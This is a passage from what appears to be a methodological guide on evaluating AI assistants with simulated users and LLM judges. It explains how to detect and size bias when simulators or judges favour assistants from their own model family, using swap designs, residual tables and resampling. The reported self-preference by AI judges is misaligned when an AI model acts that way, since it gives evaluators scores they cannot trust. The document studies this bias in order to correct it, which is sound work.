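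Three existing sets of measures all failed to detect when a simulated user favors assistants from its own model family. They mostly check whether the simulated user follows its instructions and resembles a real user, and a biased one can do both. Detecting the bias requires comparing how the simulated user treats different assistants.

The researchers' own method does this with a satisfaction score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each user message after the first as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the assistant's work, and the end of a conversation counts as a stop. For each assistant,

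$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{accept} + \text{stop} - \text{correct} - \text{reject}}{\text{all labelled reactions} + \text{stops}}$$

Suppose a user accepts an assistant's work four times, corrects it three times, rejects it once, extends once and then stops. The score is (4 + 1 − 3 − 1) / 10 = 0.1. If a biased user had accepted the work two of the times it deserved a correction, the score would be 0.5.

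The method then ranks the assistants by satisfaction and compares the result with a trusted ranking, in this case one based on real users' reactions. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Favouritism lowered τ by 0.04 on average, a statistically reliable but small change. For comparison, swapping one neighbouring pair in a ranking of nine assistants changes τ by 0.056.

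The method detects heavy favouritism well but light favouritism poorly. The researchers mixed biased conversations into unbiased ones and measured how often the unbiased set got the better score, where 0.5 is chance. The rate was 0.99 when all of the chosen assistant's conversations were biased, 0.84 when half were, and 0.55 when a tenth were. The best older measure reached only 0.64 when all were biased.

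No one has yet shown that belonging to the same model family produces this kind of favouritism, since the simulator in the experiment was following an instruction. The method also depends on having a trusted ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so anything it consistently misses could affect both rankings in the same way.

### Rules for choosing a simulator

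An evaluator should rule out any simulator with a known tie to one of the assistants, including through training. If the comparison covers all the large developers, this may leave no capable simulator. The next best choice is to run every assistant with two simulators from different developers and publish both sets of scores, because an average would hide that an assistant does well with only one simulator.

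The remaining candidates need a trial on the evaluator's own tasks. Jain and Sandhu recommend setting a minimum fidelity and then taking the cheapest simulator that reaches it. With a minimum of 84%, the cheapest was Gemma 4 31B. Raising the minimum to 86% made it Gemini 3.5 Flash, at about three times the price. At 75% it was GPT-4.1 mini, a relative of the assistant they were testing, so an evaluator has to check whether the candidates are related to the assistant before comparing prices.

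A single fidelity figure can mislead. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria on early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 4 26B fell from fourth to last. Which ranking matters depends on the test. A simulator that discloses information too early is useless for evaluating whether assistants ask the right questions, but if only the final outcome counts, one that wanders off its goal is a much bigger problem.

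Whatever checks the simulator should be unrelated to it, and should be a program where possible. Jain and Sandhu's grader was a Claude model, as was one of the simulators, though that simulator ranked only third for fidelity. In their phone support tasks, the simulated customer sometimes has to change a setting on the phone, and a program can verify the change. The customer failed to make a required change in 54 of 658 conversations, 23 of which had passed all the grader's criteria.

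Published results should include the simulator's exact version and its prompt, in the language used. Chang and colleagues point out that the Artificial Analysis leaderboard uses Qwen3-235B as the customer for τ²-bench, while they used Claude Sonnet 5 and two other developers' reports don't identify a simulator. Changing the simulator can move scores so much that scores from these sources can't go into one ranking.

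Finally, the evaluator should count how many of each assistant's failures the simulator caused, as Yano and colleagues did. A strict simulator will cause failures for every assistant, but if one has far more or far fewer of them than the rest, someone should read its conversations before trusting its ranking.

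## Changing one role at a time

An evaluator can test whether using models from the same family raised a score by replacing one model, keeping everything else the same and seeing which scores change. The right replacement depends on which relationship between the models the evaluator suspects is responsible, and some replacements cost much more than others.

### What each swap costs

Suppose an evaluator is comparing three assistants, one each from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, on 100 tasks, and each family can also supply a simulator and a judge. With one simulator and one judge, the test takes 300 conversations and 300 gradings, and it can't separate quality from kinship. These designs can do more:

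| Design | Conversations | Gradings | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade the stored conversations with all three judges | 300 | 900 | A judge favouring its relative | Help the simulator gave during the conversation |
| Rerun the conversations with all three simulators, keeping one judge | 900 | 900 | A simulator helping its relative | Favouritism by the judge |
| Change simulator and judge together, always from the same family | 900 | 900 | The combined advantage of a related pair | Which of the two caused it |
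| Cross all three roles | 900 | 2,700 | Each tie separately, and their combinations | Biases that all three families share |

The full cross pairs every assistant with every simulator on every task, which makes 3 × 3 × 100 = 900 conversations. Judges grade finished transcripts, so all three can grade the same 900. Changing the simulator and judge together still requires 900 conversations and saves only 1,800 gradings.

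Grading conversations usually costs less than simulating them. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer useful help that the user didn't ask for, producing 198 simulated dialogues cost about $80 to $120, or 40 to 60 cents each. Having 16 models write 624 replies each, and grading them all, cost $300 to $500 plus some local computing, or 3 to 5 cents per reply. At those rates, the 900 conversations in the example would cost about $360 to $550 and the 2,700 gradings about $80 to $135, though grading a whole conversation may cost more than grading one reply.

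These figures assume one run per task, but simulated conversations vary from run to run. When *Re2A* (2026), which tests systems that recommend products in conversation, replaced its GPT-5.2 simulator with Claude Opus 4.8, it reran 1,000 sessions per system, ten for each of 100 starting points. The totals also grow quickly with the number of families. Five families would need 2,500 conversations and 12,500 gradings.

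*ProactBench* avoided a full cross for this reason. Every model answered at the same points in the same stored dialogues, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had played the assistant. This design is cheap and gives every model identical user messages, but the simulated user never reacts to the model under test. When GPT-5.5 played the assistant in 20 of the dialogues instead, the small model Qwen3.5-9B fell from first place to seventh on one of the three measures.

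Evaluators can use fewer gradings if the judges take turns. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the same questions and grade each other, then simulated smaller designs with five gradings per question. When one judge graded five answers, the leader differed from that of the full set of gradings 51% of the time, compared with 27% when all five judges graded one answer and 20% when each judge graded a different answer. Taking turns cancels differences in the judges' average strictness, but a judge's favour for particular models still affects its share of the gradings.

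None of these swaps changes the models that wrote or selected the tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests assistants that work with images, used Claude Opus 4.5 to check which scenarios were solvable and acknowledges that this may inflate the scores of Claude models. Replacing the judge, also a Claude model, would not remove any such advantage.

### Regrading stored conversations

In *ProactBench*, GPT-5.4 planned the dialogues, played the user, wrote the rubrics and graded the replies. The researchers regraded 50 dialogues with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. These are the overall scores, out of 100, for four of the seven models they regraded:

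| Model tested | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |

GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each got their best score from the judge in their own family. Qwen, which had no judge from its own family, got the highest score from both new judges. Each score has a margin of error of six or seven points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

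GPT-5.5 was strongest at offering a useful next step once the user's task was finished. Its lead over the runner-up on that measure shrank from 25.5 points with the GPT judge to 8.2 with Claude as judge and 5.0 with Kimi. The researchers treat the smaller margins as more cautious estimates. Even those may be too large, because GPT-5.4 still wrote the user's messages and the rubrics that Claude and Kimi applied.

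Regrading can also confirm a ranking while changing the size of the lead. Zhu and colleagues repeated their test on ten-turn simulated therapy sessions, and four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and GPT-5.2 second. On a 5-point scale, Claude's lead was 0.29 points with the GPT judge and 1.45 with the Claude judge.

A practical way to report such results is to state which findings hold with every judge. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) used a judge from the same family as the simulator and one of the tested models. After three judges from outside the family regraded that model's responses, the researchers labelled some findings as specific to the original judge. Their clearest result, a decline in following instructions, did not need regrading because a program measured it.

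### Rerunning conversations with another simulator

*TurnFlow* (2026) tests whether assistants keep track of a user whose constraints change during a conversation. On 100 scenarios, it replaced the Gemini user simulator with a GPT model and then a DeepSeek model, keeping the judge the same. No assistant's pass rate changed by more than four points. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 31% of scenarios with the Gemini simulator and 30% and 29% with the other two. Claude Opus 4.6, which is not from the same family as any of the simulators, had the highest pass rate with all three.

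The result is reassuring for *TurnFlow*, but its language model has little room for favouritism. A program chooses what the simulated user does next, and the model mainly interprets the assistant's reply and words the user's message. Simulators that make their own decisions can change scores much more, as the 15-point range among Jain and Sandhu's seven simulators showed. With 100 scenarios, the test would also probably miss a family effect of two or three points.

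A rerun with a single assistant, such as the one in *Lost in Simulation*, can't show a family effect, and a correlation can't replace a rerun. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the simulated user performed better in runs where the assistant also performed better (r = 0.81), and the researchers concluded that weak assistants confuse the simulated user. But a simulator that works well with certain assistants could produce the same correlation.

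A replacement simulator may also be tied to a particular assistant through its training data. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) analysed simulators trained on people's conversations with one assistant. In their example, customers buy a good item 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its customers bought something. A new assistant that always recommends the good item should sell to 80% of customers. But if the simulator was trained on conversations labelled with their outcomes, and an evaluator assigns those outcomes at the old rate, only half of the simulated customers will buy. The improvement then won't show up in the simulation, whatever families the models come from. The researchers recommend steering simulators with traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience,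 or with a mood that the simulator updates at each turn.

### Changing both, or crossing them

Ye and colleagues changed the user simulator and the judge together in *Claw-Eval*, so opposite biases in the two roles could cancel out. If the simulator helped an assistant from its own model family and the judge marked that assistant down, the combined score could look neutral.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studied AI agents that negotiate for a user. It paired each of three models playing the user with each of three playing the agent, and ran 100 negotiations per pair in each of two games. A formula calculated each side's payout, so no judge could affect it. The researchers measured how much an agent's payout rose when it had a user to consult.

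In a game about splitting $100, replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 5 as the user reduced this gain by 11 points for a Claude agent and by about 16 each for a DeepSeek and a GPT agent. In a game about selling a bicycle, the same replacement increased the gain by 2.6 points for the Claude agent, 6.7 for DeepSeek and 5.7 for GPT. Compared with the other two agents, the Claude agent fared better from the replacement in the first game but worse in the second, so these results give no consistent sign of a family effect.

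The study also shows how a crossed design can end up with missing combinations. Claude Opus 5 had played the user in an earlier trial, but the researchers had to leave it out because its service later refused the requests, classifying them as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Evaluators should try every combination on a few tasks before paying for the whole design.

### GAUGE: two simulators, four judges and a verifiable reward

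In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani and colleagues combined a judge swap with a simulator swap and compared both with a verifiable reward. They used 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most ran at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. After exclusions, this gave 25 assistants.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in about 3,700 conversations with the assistants on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks. Two Claude and two GPT models judged the conversations. The researchers then reran the test with GPT-5.4 as the customer and the same judge, adding 2,850 conversations. Because they changed the judge and the customer separately, the results can't show whether a GPT customer and a GPT judge together favour GPT assistants more than either does alone.

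The researchers averaged the judge's scores and the verifiable rewards separately for each assistant, ranked the 25 assistants by each average, and compared the two rankings. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.94 with the Claude customer and 0.93 with the GPT customer, where 1 means identical rankings. The rerun with the GPT customer covered 114 tasks per assistant, which is the number of retail tasks, so its 0.93 is probably better compared with the Claude customer's 0.95 on retail alone.

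Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a shared model family between simulator and assistants doesn't explain the ranking. The correlations support a narrower conclusion, that the judge's scores track the reward well with either simulated customer. Both measures come from the same conversations, so if a Claude customer helped Claude assistants complete more tasks, both would rise and the correlation could stay high. Detecting such help requires comparing each assistant's reward across the two customers to see whether Claude assistants lose more than the others when the customer isn't Claude.

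Absolute scores were less stable. A separate test used 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, some deliberately weakened by limits on reply length or number of steps. When GPT-5.4 became the customer, mean reward fell from 0.32 to 0.21, and the share of judge-approved conversations that had actually failed rose from 43.6% to 66.7%.

#### Which judge is wrong?

GPT-5.5 graded the same conversations about 0.8 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 did on the 7-point scale. This gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude assistants than for the others. If GPT-5.5 were simply stricter, the gap would be about the same for every assistant. A gap of about 0.6 points for the others and 1.35 for Claude assistants would fit both figures. For the other pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the gap was 0.67 points wider for Claude assistants.

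Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to self-preference in the Claude judge. But the figure would be the same if Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude assistants 0.75 points too high or if GPT-5.5 scored them 0.75 points too low. The verifiable reward offers a clue:

| Assistant | Reward | Rank by reward | Rank by Claude Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (temperature 0.7) | 0.87 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
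| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.81 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 (temperature 0.7) | 0.74 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B (temperature 0.7) | 0.59 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The six Claude assistants had an average rank of 5.5 by reward, 7.7 by the Claude judge and 10.5 by the GPT-5.5 judge. Both judges ranked them lower than the reward did, GPT-5.5 by more, so much of the 0.75 points may come from GPT-5.5. The ranks aren't enough to confirm this, because GPT-5.5 also placed two Qwen assistants far above their reward ranks, which pushed the Claude assistants down. The rubric also put company policy ahead of the outcome, so a judge may have had good reasons to depart from the reward.

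Both judges placed the three GPT assistants first, second and third, while the reward placed them third, seventh and ninth. Bodhwani and colleagues describe this as a preference for a similar style. It may also mean that the GPT assistants followed the shop's procedures more carefully. Either way, replacing a Claude judge with a GPT judge can't reveal a preference both judges share, because that preference cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one judge's scores from the other's.

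Favouritism by the GPT judge towards GPT assistants would also barely affect the 0.75 figure. Three of the 19 assistants in the comparison group are GPT models, so favouring them by a full point would add only 0.16 if each assistant counts equally.

### Why stable rankings don't protect close decisions

A correlation of 0.94 sounds safe, but the 25 assistants ranged from a reward of 0.28 to 0.87, and most pairs were easy to order. The usual formula for a rank correlation is

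$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an assistant's two ranks and $n$ is the number of assistants. If a judge put the best eight of 25 assistants in exactly the reverse order and ranked the rest perfectly, $\sum d^2$ would be 168 and the correlation would still be 0.935. Someone choosing among those eight would get the worst possible advice from a judge whose ranking looked excellent.

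Release decisions usually involve close candidates, such as the current version of an assistant and a slightly changed one. In *GAUGE*, 87 pairs of assistants differed in reward by less than 0.1. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assistant with the lower reward in 27 of them, or 31% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 50%), compared with 0.9% of the pairs that were further apart. Some of these errors may come from the reward, because most assistants' average rewards have a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04, which is large enough to put a close pair in the wrong order.

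Averaging all four judges also got 27 of the 87 pairs wrong. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the judges misordering the same pairs, but their other figures suggest that the overlap is only partial. Of the 60 close pairs that at least one of five measures misordered, all five misordered only four. Leaving a pair undecided when the difference in its judge scores was no larger than the noise cut the error rate to 14.8%, but it left at least half of the close pairs without a verdict.

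### Why they don't protect a pass mark

Pass marks are even more sensitive than rankings to a change of simulator or judge, because a shift that affects every assistant equally can change which ones pass without changing their order. Suppose a company releases any assistant that averages at least 5 out of 7. If the usual difference of 0.8 applied, an assistant that gets 5.2 from Claude Opus 4.8 would get about 4.4 from GPT-5.5 and fail. Likewise, the 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass a required mean reward of 0.25 with the Claude customer and fail it with the GPT customer. A pass mark therefore holds only for the simulator and judge used to set it. After replacing either, the evaluator should rerun some assistants of known quality and set the mark again.

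A judge's preference for its own model family can lift an assistant above a pass mark without changing its rank. If the judge adds 0.75 points to a related assistant that deserves 4.5, the assistant scores 5.25 and passes a mark of 5, but it still ranks between competitors at 3.5 and 5.5.

A pass mark can also mislead because it measures the wrong thing. In *GAUGE*, the three human raters graded 150 conversations and gave 40 of them at least 5 out of 7 for satisfaction. The assistant had failed the customer's task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), nearly the same failure rate as in the whole sample (57.3%), so a satisfied rating gave no information about success. One weakened assistant, limited to six steps, completed none of its tasks, but the human raters gave it an average of 4.6, the highest of the four most heavily weakened versions.

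Replacing the judge didn't solve this problem. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated satisfaction from the visible messages alone, 59.5% of the conversations that each found satisfying had failed, even with a lower threshold for the stricter GPT-5.5. Giving the judge more information helped much more. Across the full set of about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% failed, compared with 20.0% of those that the Claude judge approved after seeing the tool calls and the customer's goal.

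## Separating the family effect from quality and strictness

When an evaluator tests every assistant with every judge or simulator, two subtractions from the table of scores remove differences in the assistants' quality and in the judges' or simulators' strictness. The remainder is usually small, so the evaluator also has to estimate how much of it could be due to chance.

### Two subtractions

Put the assistants in the rows of the table and the graders in the columns. A grader can be a judge, a simulator, or one model that does both jobs. The score $Y_{ag}$ that assistant $a$ gets from grader $g$ is then a shorter version of the earlier sum of quality, strictness, pairing terms and noise:

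$$Y_{ag} = Q_a - S_g + F_{ag} + \varepsilon$$

Here $S_g$ is the grader's strictness in whichever roles it fills, and $F_{ag}$ is whatever is peculiar to that pairing. All assistants face the same graders, so the differences between row means reflect quality. All graders test the same assistants, so the differences between column means reflect strictness. Subtracting both means takes away the overall level of the scores twice, so the grand mean has to go back in once:

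$$R_{ag} = Y_{ag} - \bar{Y}_{a\cdot} - \bar{Y}_{\cdot g} + \bar{Y}$$

The residual $R_{ag}$ is the number of points by which a pairing's score exceeds what its row and column predict. The residuals in each row and column sum to zero, so they measure only relative favour. A grader that looks unusually generous to one assistant must look harsh to another.

To get one figure for the whole table, average the residuals of the same-family cells. Suppose each of $k$ families supplies one assistant and one grader. Let $D$ be the mean score of the same-family cells and $O$ the mean of all the others. The row means average out to the grand mean, and so do the column means, which leaves an average same-family residual of $D - \bar{Y}$. But the grand mean itself contains the same-family cells, and this shrinks the difference to $\frac{k-1}{k}(D-O)$. Undoing the shrinkage gives

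$$D - O = \frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f} R_{ff}$$

where $R_{ff}$ is the residual for family $f$'s own assistant and grader. In a balanced table, then, the average family effect is just the same-family mean minus the mean of the other cells. *Who Judges Matters* uses this difference as its overall measure. The shortcut fails if cells are missing or one family has more assistants than another, because the same-family cells may then contain more than their share of good assistants or lenient graders. A regression that estimates quality, strictness and kinship together, like the one Spiliopoulou and colleagues used, can handle such tables.

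### Working through Claw-Eval

The multi-turn part of *Claw-Eval* has 38 consultations. In one, the simulated user is about five years into a 30-year mortgage and wants advice on paying some of it off early. The assistant has to ask for the interest rate, the outstanding debt and other facts before it can answer well. Each assistant tries every task three times, and its score is the percentage of tasks it passes on all three attempts.

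Ye and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as both simulated user and judge in their main test of 14 assistants. They then reran three of the assistants with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, and again with GPT-5.4. They published the nine scores below. The means and the calculation that follows are additions to their analysis.

| Assistant | Claude as grader | Gemini as grader | GPT as grader | Row mean |
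|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 50.0 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| Column mean | 64.9 | 58.8 | 43.9 | 55.9 |

After correcting for assistant quality and grader strictness, the GPT assistant's score from its own family's grader has a residual of 5.0 points (47.4 − 54.4 − 43.9 + 55.9), meaning it scored higher than expected. Its raw score of 47.4 was below the average of 57.9 it got from the other two graders, but the GPT grader was strict with all three assistants, and its mean score was 21 points below the Claude grader's. The Claude assistant scored 11.8 points higher with the Claude grader than with the other two on average. But the Claude grader was the most lenient for all three assistants, and the residual is −1.2.

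| Residual (points) | Claude as grader | Gemini as grader | GPT as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **−1.2** | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.1 | **+2.3** | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.9 | −2.0 | **+5.0** |

In the original scores, the same-family cells, in bold, average 57.9 and the other six average 54.8, so the family effect is 3.1 points. One task out of 38 accounts for 2.6 points. Assistants passed 66 of 114 tasks with a related grader and 125 of 228 with an unrelated one. At the unrelated graders' rate, they would have passed 62 or 63 of the 114, so the effect amounts to three or four tasks.

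The largest residual in the table, a negative one, is for two unrelated models, the Gemini assistant and the GPT grader. Because rows and columns sum to zero, it pushes up the other residuals in its row and column, including Gemini's with its own grader and GPT's with its own. This may explain some of the apparent family favour.

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, similarly compares three judges across 25 models. Llama 4 Maverick was a lenient judge and seemed to favour itself, but its residual was only −0.009 after the researchers adjusted for leniency. They concluded that there was no material self-preference because no judge's residual for its own text exceeded 0.058, the largest of the other 72 residuals. That test is easy to pass, since the largest of so many residuals will be sizeable by chance. It is more convincing that all three judges' residuals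 for their own text were smaller than the typical residual of 0.016.

### Why other calculations give other numbers

Ye and colleagues argue that a bias towards Claude would make Claude's lead largest with Claude as grader. Its lead over the runner-up was 2.6 points with the Claude grader, 5.3 with Gemini and 2.6 with GPT. This fits the residual of −1.2, but 2.6 points is one task and 5.3 is two. The runner-up also changes from Gemini to GPT with the GPT grader. The argument concerns only Claude, so it can't show whether the GPT grader helped the GPT assistant.

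They checked the other two families separately by measuring how much each assistant's score fell when its own family replaced Claude as grader. GPT-5.4 lost 13.1 points, 11.9 fewer than the other two assistants' average loss of 25.0. Gemini lost 7.9 points, 2.7 more than the 5.2 that each of the others lost. The residuals were +5.0 for GPT-5.4 and +2.3 for Gemini.

For GPT, the gap between the residual of 5.0 and the published 11.9 is mostly due to scale. A residual compares a cell with averages that include the cell itself. In a three-by-three table, if only one grader gave its relative $f$ extra points, the residual would be $\frac{4}{9}f$. A residual of 5.0 therefore means a favour of about 11 points, close to the published figure. The 0.75 points that Bodhwani and colleagues reported is also a difference of differences, so it can't be compared directly with a residual.

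For Gemini, even the sign of the family effect depends on the comparison. Ye and colleagues used only the Claude grader as the baseline, while the residual also includes the GPT grader, which gave Gemini 34.2. Gemini's own grader looks harsh next to the Claude grader and generous next to the GPT grader. Three columns of scores aren't enough to show which grader treats Gemini normally.

### What the joint replacement leaves mixed

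Ye and colleagues reran the conversations because regrading the stored transcripts would have kept the user turns Claude wrote. But they replaced the simulator and judge together, so each residual includes the assistant's fit with the simulator, its fit with the judge, and any extra effect of combining all three models. The column means also mix the effects of the two roles. Scores may have been lower with GPT in both roles because the simulated user gave out information more slowly, the judge was stricter, or both. Ye and colleagues mention both explanations and warn against comparing scores across columns.

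The reruns already contain most of the data needed to separate the family effect from quality and strictness. Three assistants, three simulators, 38 tasks and three attempts make 1,026 conversations, each graded by the model that played the user. Having the other two judges grade them too would add 2,052 gradings and no new conversations. Averaging over the judges would then give a table of results by simulator, and averaging over the simulators would give one by judge.

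Adding a few unrelated assistants would also help. Every assistant in the rerun is related to one of the graders, so the family effect influences every row mean and column mean. *Claw-Eval*'s other 11 assistants include several with no known tie to Claude, Gemini or GPT, and their scores would show how strict each grader is without the family effect.

### Pairwise grading and strictness

When judges choose between two answers, their strictness cancels out because each comparison awards exactly one point. In *Who Judges Matters*, every judge family's column therefore has a mean of 0.5 over the four families compared. The grand mean is also 0.5, so it cancels the column mean, and the residual is a family's win rate under its own judge minus its average win rate under all four judges.

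For Qwen's answers, those two rates are 62.0% and 56.3%, which leaves a residual of 5.7 points. Multiplying it by 4/3 gives the 7.6-point lift the study reports. Answer quality still has to be removed. The raw gap within each judge's own verdicts includes it, which is why that gap tracked ability so closely (r = 0.95).

Judges can still differ in how readily they call a tie. The researchers tried a fifth family, Falcon, whose judge declared ties in 88.5% of cases, against an average of 3.4% for the others. They dropped it under criteria set in advance, partly because its answers also did badly. A judge that declares so many ties puts nearly every cell close to 0.5, so it would show almost no family effect even if it favored some families.

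Pairwise grading doesn't show whether an assistant clears a pass mark. Checking that requires measuring how strict the judges are. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, estimated the strictness of five judges together. The most lenient and the strictest were 1.10 apart on a log-odds scale, about a third of the range of ability among the models tested. Developers can subtract a judge's offset on this scale once they know it, but they can't estimate a new judge's offset until that judge has graded some of the same material.

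Neither method detects a preference that all the graders share, because it raises the assistant's row mean and both methods treat that as quality. Human scores help, but the regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted to them assumes that judges and people share preferences apart from favouritism. If a judge likes long answers more than people do but writes short ones, the regression will understate how much the judge favours itself.

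### Resampling by task

Nine cells from 38 tasks would come out differently with another 38 tasks. The usual way to estimate by how much is a bootstrap:

1. Draw 38 tasks at random from the 38, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every task drawn, take all its results: nine pairings of assistant and grader, with three attempts each.
3. Rebuild the table and recompute the family effect.
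4. Repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Drawing single conversations instead would treat 27 conversations about one mortgage as 27 independent pieces of evidence. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used 15 tasks with five attempts each and found that intervals computed from attempts were typically about 1.5 times narrower than those computed from tasks.

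Tasks can also resemble each other. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) built 201 tasks from 47 templates and resampled the templates. *Claw-Eval*'s full set has 300 tasks but only 245 distinct scenarios, because some appear in both Chinese and English. An evaluator should draw both versions together when resampling. The resemblance doesn't always affect the results much. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of game programming, has 84 tasks set in 11 shared game worlds, and resampling the worlds instead of the tasks barely changed its error estimates.

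The spread between repeated runs shows how stable scores are on the same tasks, but it leaves out the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains. In *Claw-Eval*'s main multi-turn test, the average scores of the three rerun assistants varied by only 0.6 to 2.5 points between attempts, with every attempt using the same 38 tasks.

### How many tasks a 3-point effect needs

A bootstrap needs the results for each task, but the published totals are enough for an approximation. If $p$ is the overall pass rate, $n$ the number of tasks and $k$ the number of families, and all cells are independent, the standard error of the average family effect is

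$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{(k-1)\,n}}$$

With $p = 0.56$, $k = 3$ and $n = 38$, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the estimate of 3.1 has a 95% interval from about −8 to 14. A task that is hard for one assistant is usually hard for the others too, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. If shared difficulty accounts for half the variance, the standard error falls to 4.0 and the interval runs from about −5 to 11. A single family's residual is about as uncertain. GPT's residual of 5.0 has a standard error of 5.4 if the cells are independent, or 3.8 with the shared difficulty.

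The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably tell apart from noise. With the usual settings, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it is 2.8 standard errors. For *Claw-Eval*'s rerun that is 16 points. Solving for the number of tasks gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,p(1-p)}{(k-1)\,\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the effect to detect, written as a fraction. For 3 points, $n$ is about 1,100 tasks, or about 550 if shared difficulty accounts for half the variance. At 27 conversations per task, the larger figure means roughly 29,000 conversations. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

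There are easier ways to gain precision. Collecting more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5% in an example by Miller (2024), cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Comparing models task by task also helps. With 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, *OpenGameEval* could typically detect a difference of 9.2 points between two models when it paired their results by task, compared with 18.3 points when it didn't.

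For testing the judge alone, regrading is also less noisy than rerunning, because every judge grades the same conversations. Finer scores also reduce noise, since counting only tasks passed on all three attempts turns three conversations into one yes or no. The choice of measure can change how models rank. In the main multi-turn test, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks passed every time, but Gemini had the higher average score, 80.2 against 79.6. Ye and colleagues published only the stricter measure for the rerun.

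### Reading a result that is not significant

Replacing a judge on a small sample and finding no significant difference doesn't show that the family has no effect, though many evaluators report it that way. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) calculated that the smallest difference its 18 paired tasks could detect was 22 to 39 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two methods on the same 200 questions. The methods disagreed on 35, and only those questions help show which method is better. The smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points, and the paper concludes that a finding of "no significant difference" at that sample size establishes very little.

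If two assistants disagreed on the same share of *Claw-Eval*'s 38 tasks, the smallest detectable difference would be 19 points, far more than the leads of one or two tasks in Ye and colleagues' argument.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) shows a good way to report such a result. It observed an effect of 0.009 but could detect only effects of about 0.033 or larger. It estimates that detecting an effect as small as the one observed would take 10 to 15 times as much data, and it states that the result is consistent with either a small effect or no effect.

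The interval is more useful than the significance result, and the evaluator should compare it with the margin that matters for the decision. If a larger test found a family effect of 0.5 points with an interval from −1.6 to 2.6, the effect wouldn't be significant either, but the interval would be narrow enough to trust an 8-point lead. *Claw-Eval*'s interval reaches at least 11 points, so it can't rule out an average family effect several times larger than the gaps between the assistants.

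Resampling tasks also shows only whether the same models would behave the same way on other tasks, not whether other families would. Chae and colleagues refitted their model of self-preference so that each of their ten judges could have its own bias. The estimates stayed the same, but the uncertainty included the differences between judges, and the average self-preference was not significant on any of the scored qualities.

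Shuffling the family labels tests this more directly. There are six ways to match *Claw-Eval*'s three assistants with its three graders, and the true matching gives a family effect of 3.1 points. Swapping the Claude and Gemini graders while leaving GPT with its own gives a larger effect, 4.4 points. The other four matchings give effects from −4.8 to 1.8. Even if the true matching had given the largest effect, that would happen by chance one time in six with only three families.

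*Who Judges Matters* ran both kinds of test on its four families. Shuffling within prompts gave p = 0.0002, which is strong evidence that these particular judges favoured models from their own families. Shuffling the family labels gave p = 0.038, which is about as low as this test can go, because there are only 24 ways to match four judges to four families.

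## Using several judges without counting the same opinion twice

Few evaluators can run the hundreds of tasks needed to measure a small family effect. Many instead try to dilute it by grading with judges from several families.

Suppose four judges from different families grade every conversation, and one of them adds 0.75 points to the score of the assistant from its own family. This raises that assistant's average by only 0.19 points. If every assistant has one judge from its family on the panel and all the judges are equally biased, each assistant gains the same 0.19 points and the ranking stays fair, though all the scores are slightly too high to compare with a fixed pass mark. An assistant with no judge from its family doesn't get this increase, which puts it at a disadvantage. If three judges decide by majority vote instead, the vote of the judge from the assistant's family affects the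 result only when the other two disagree.

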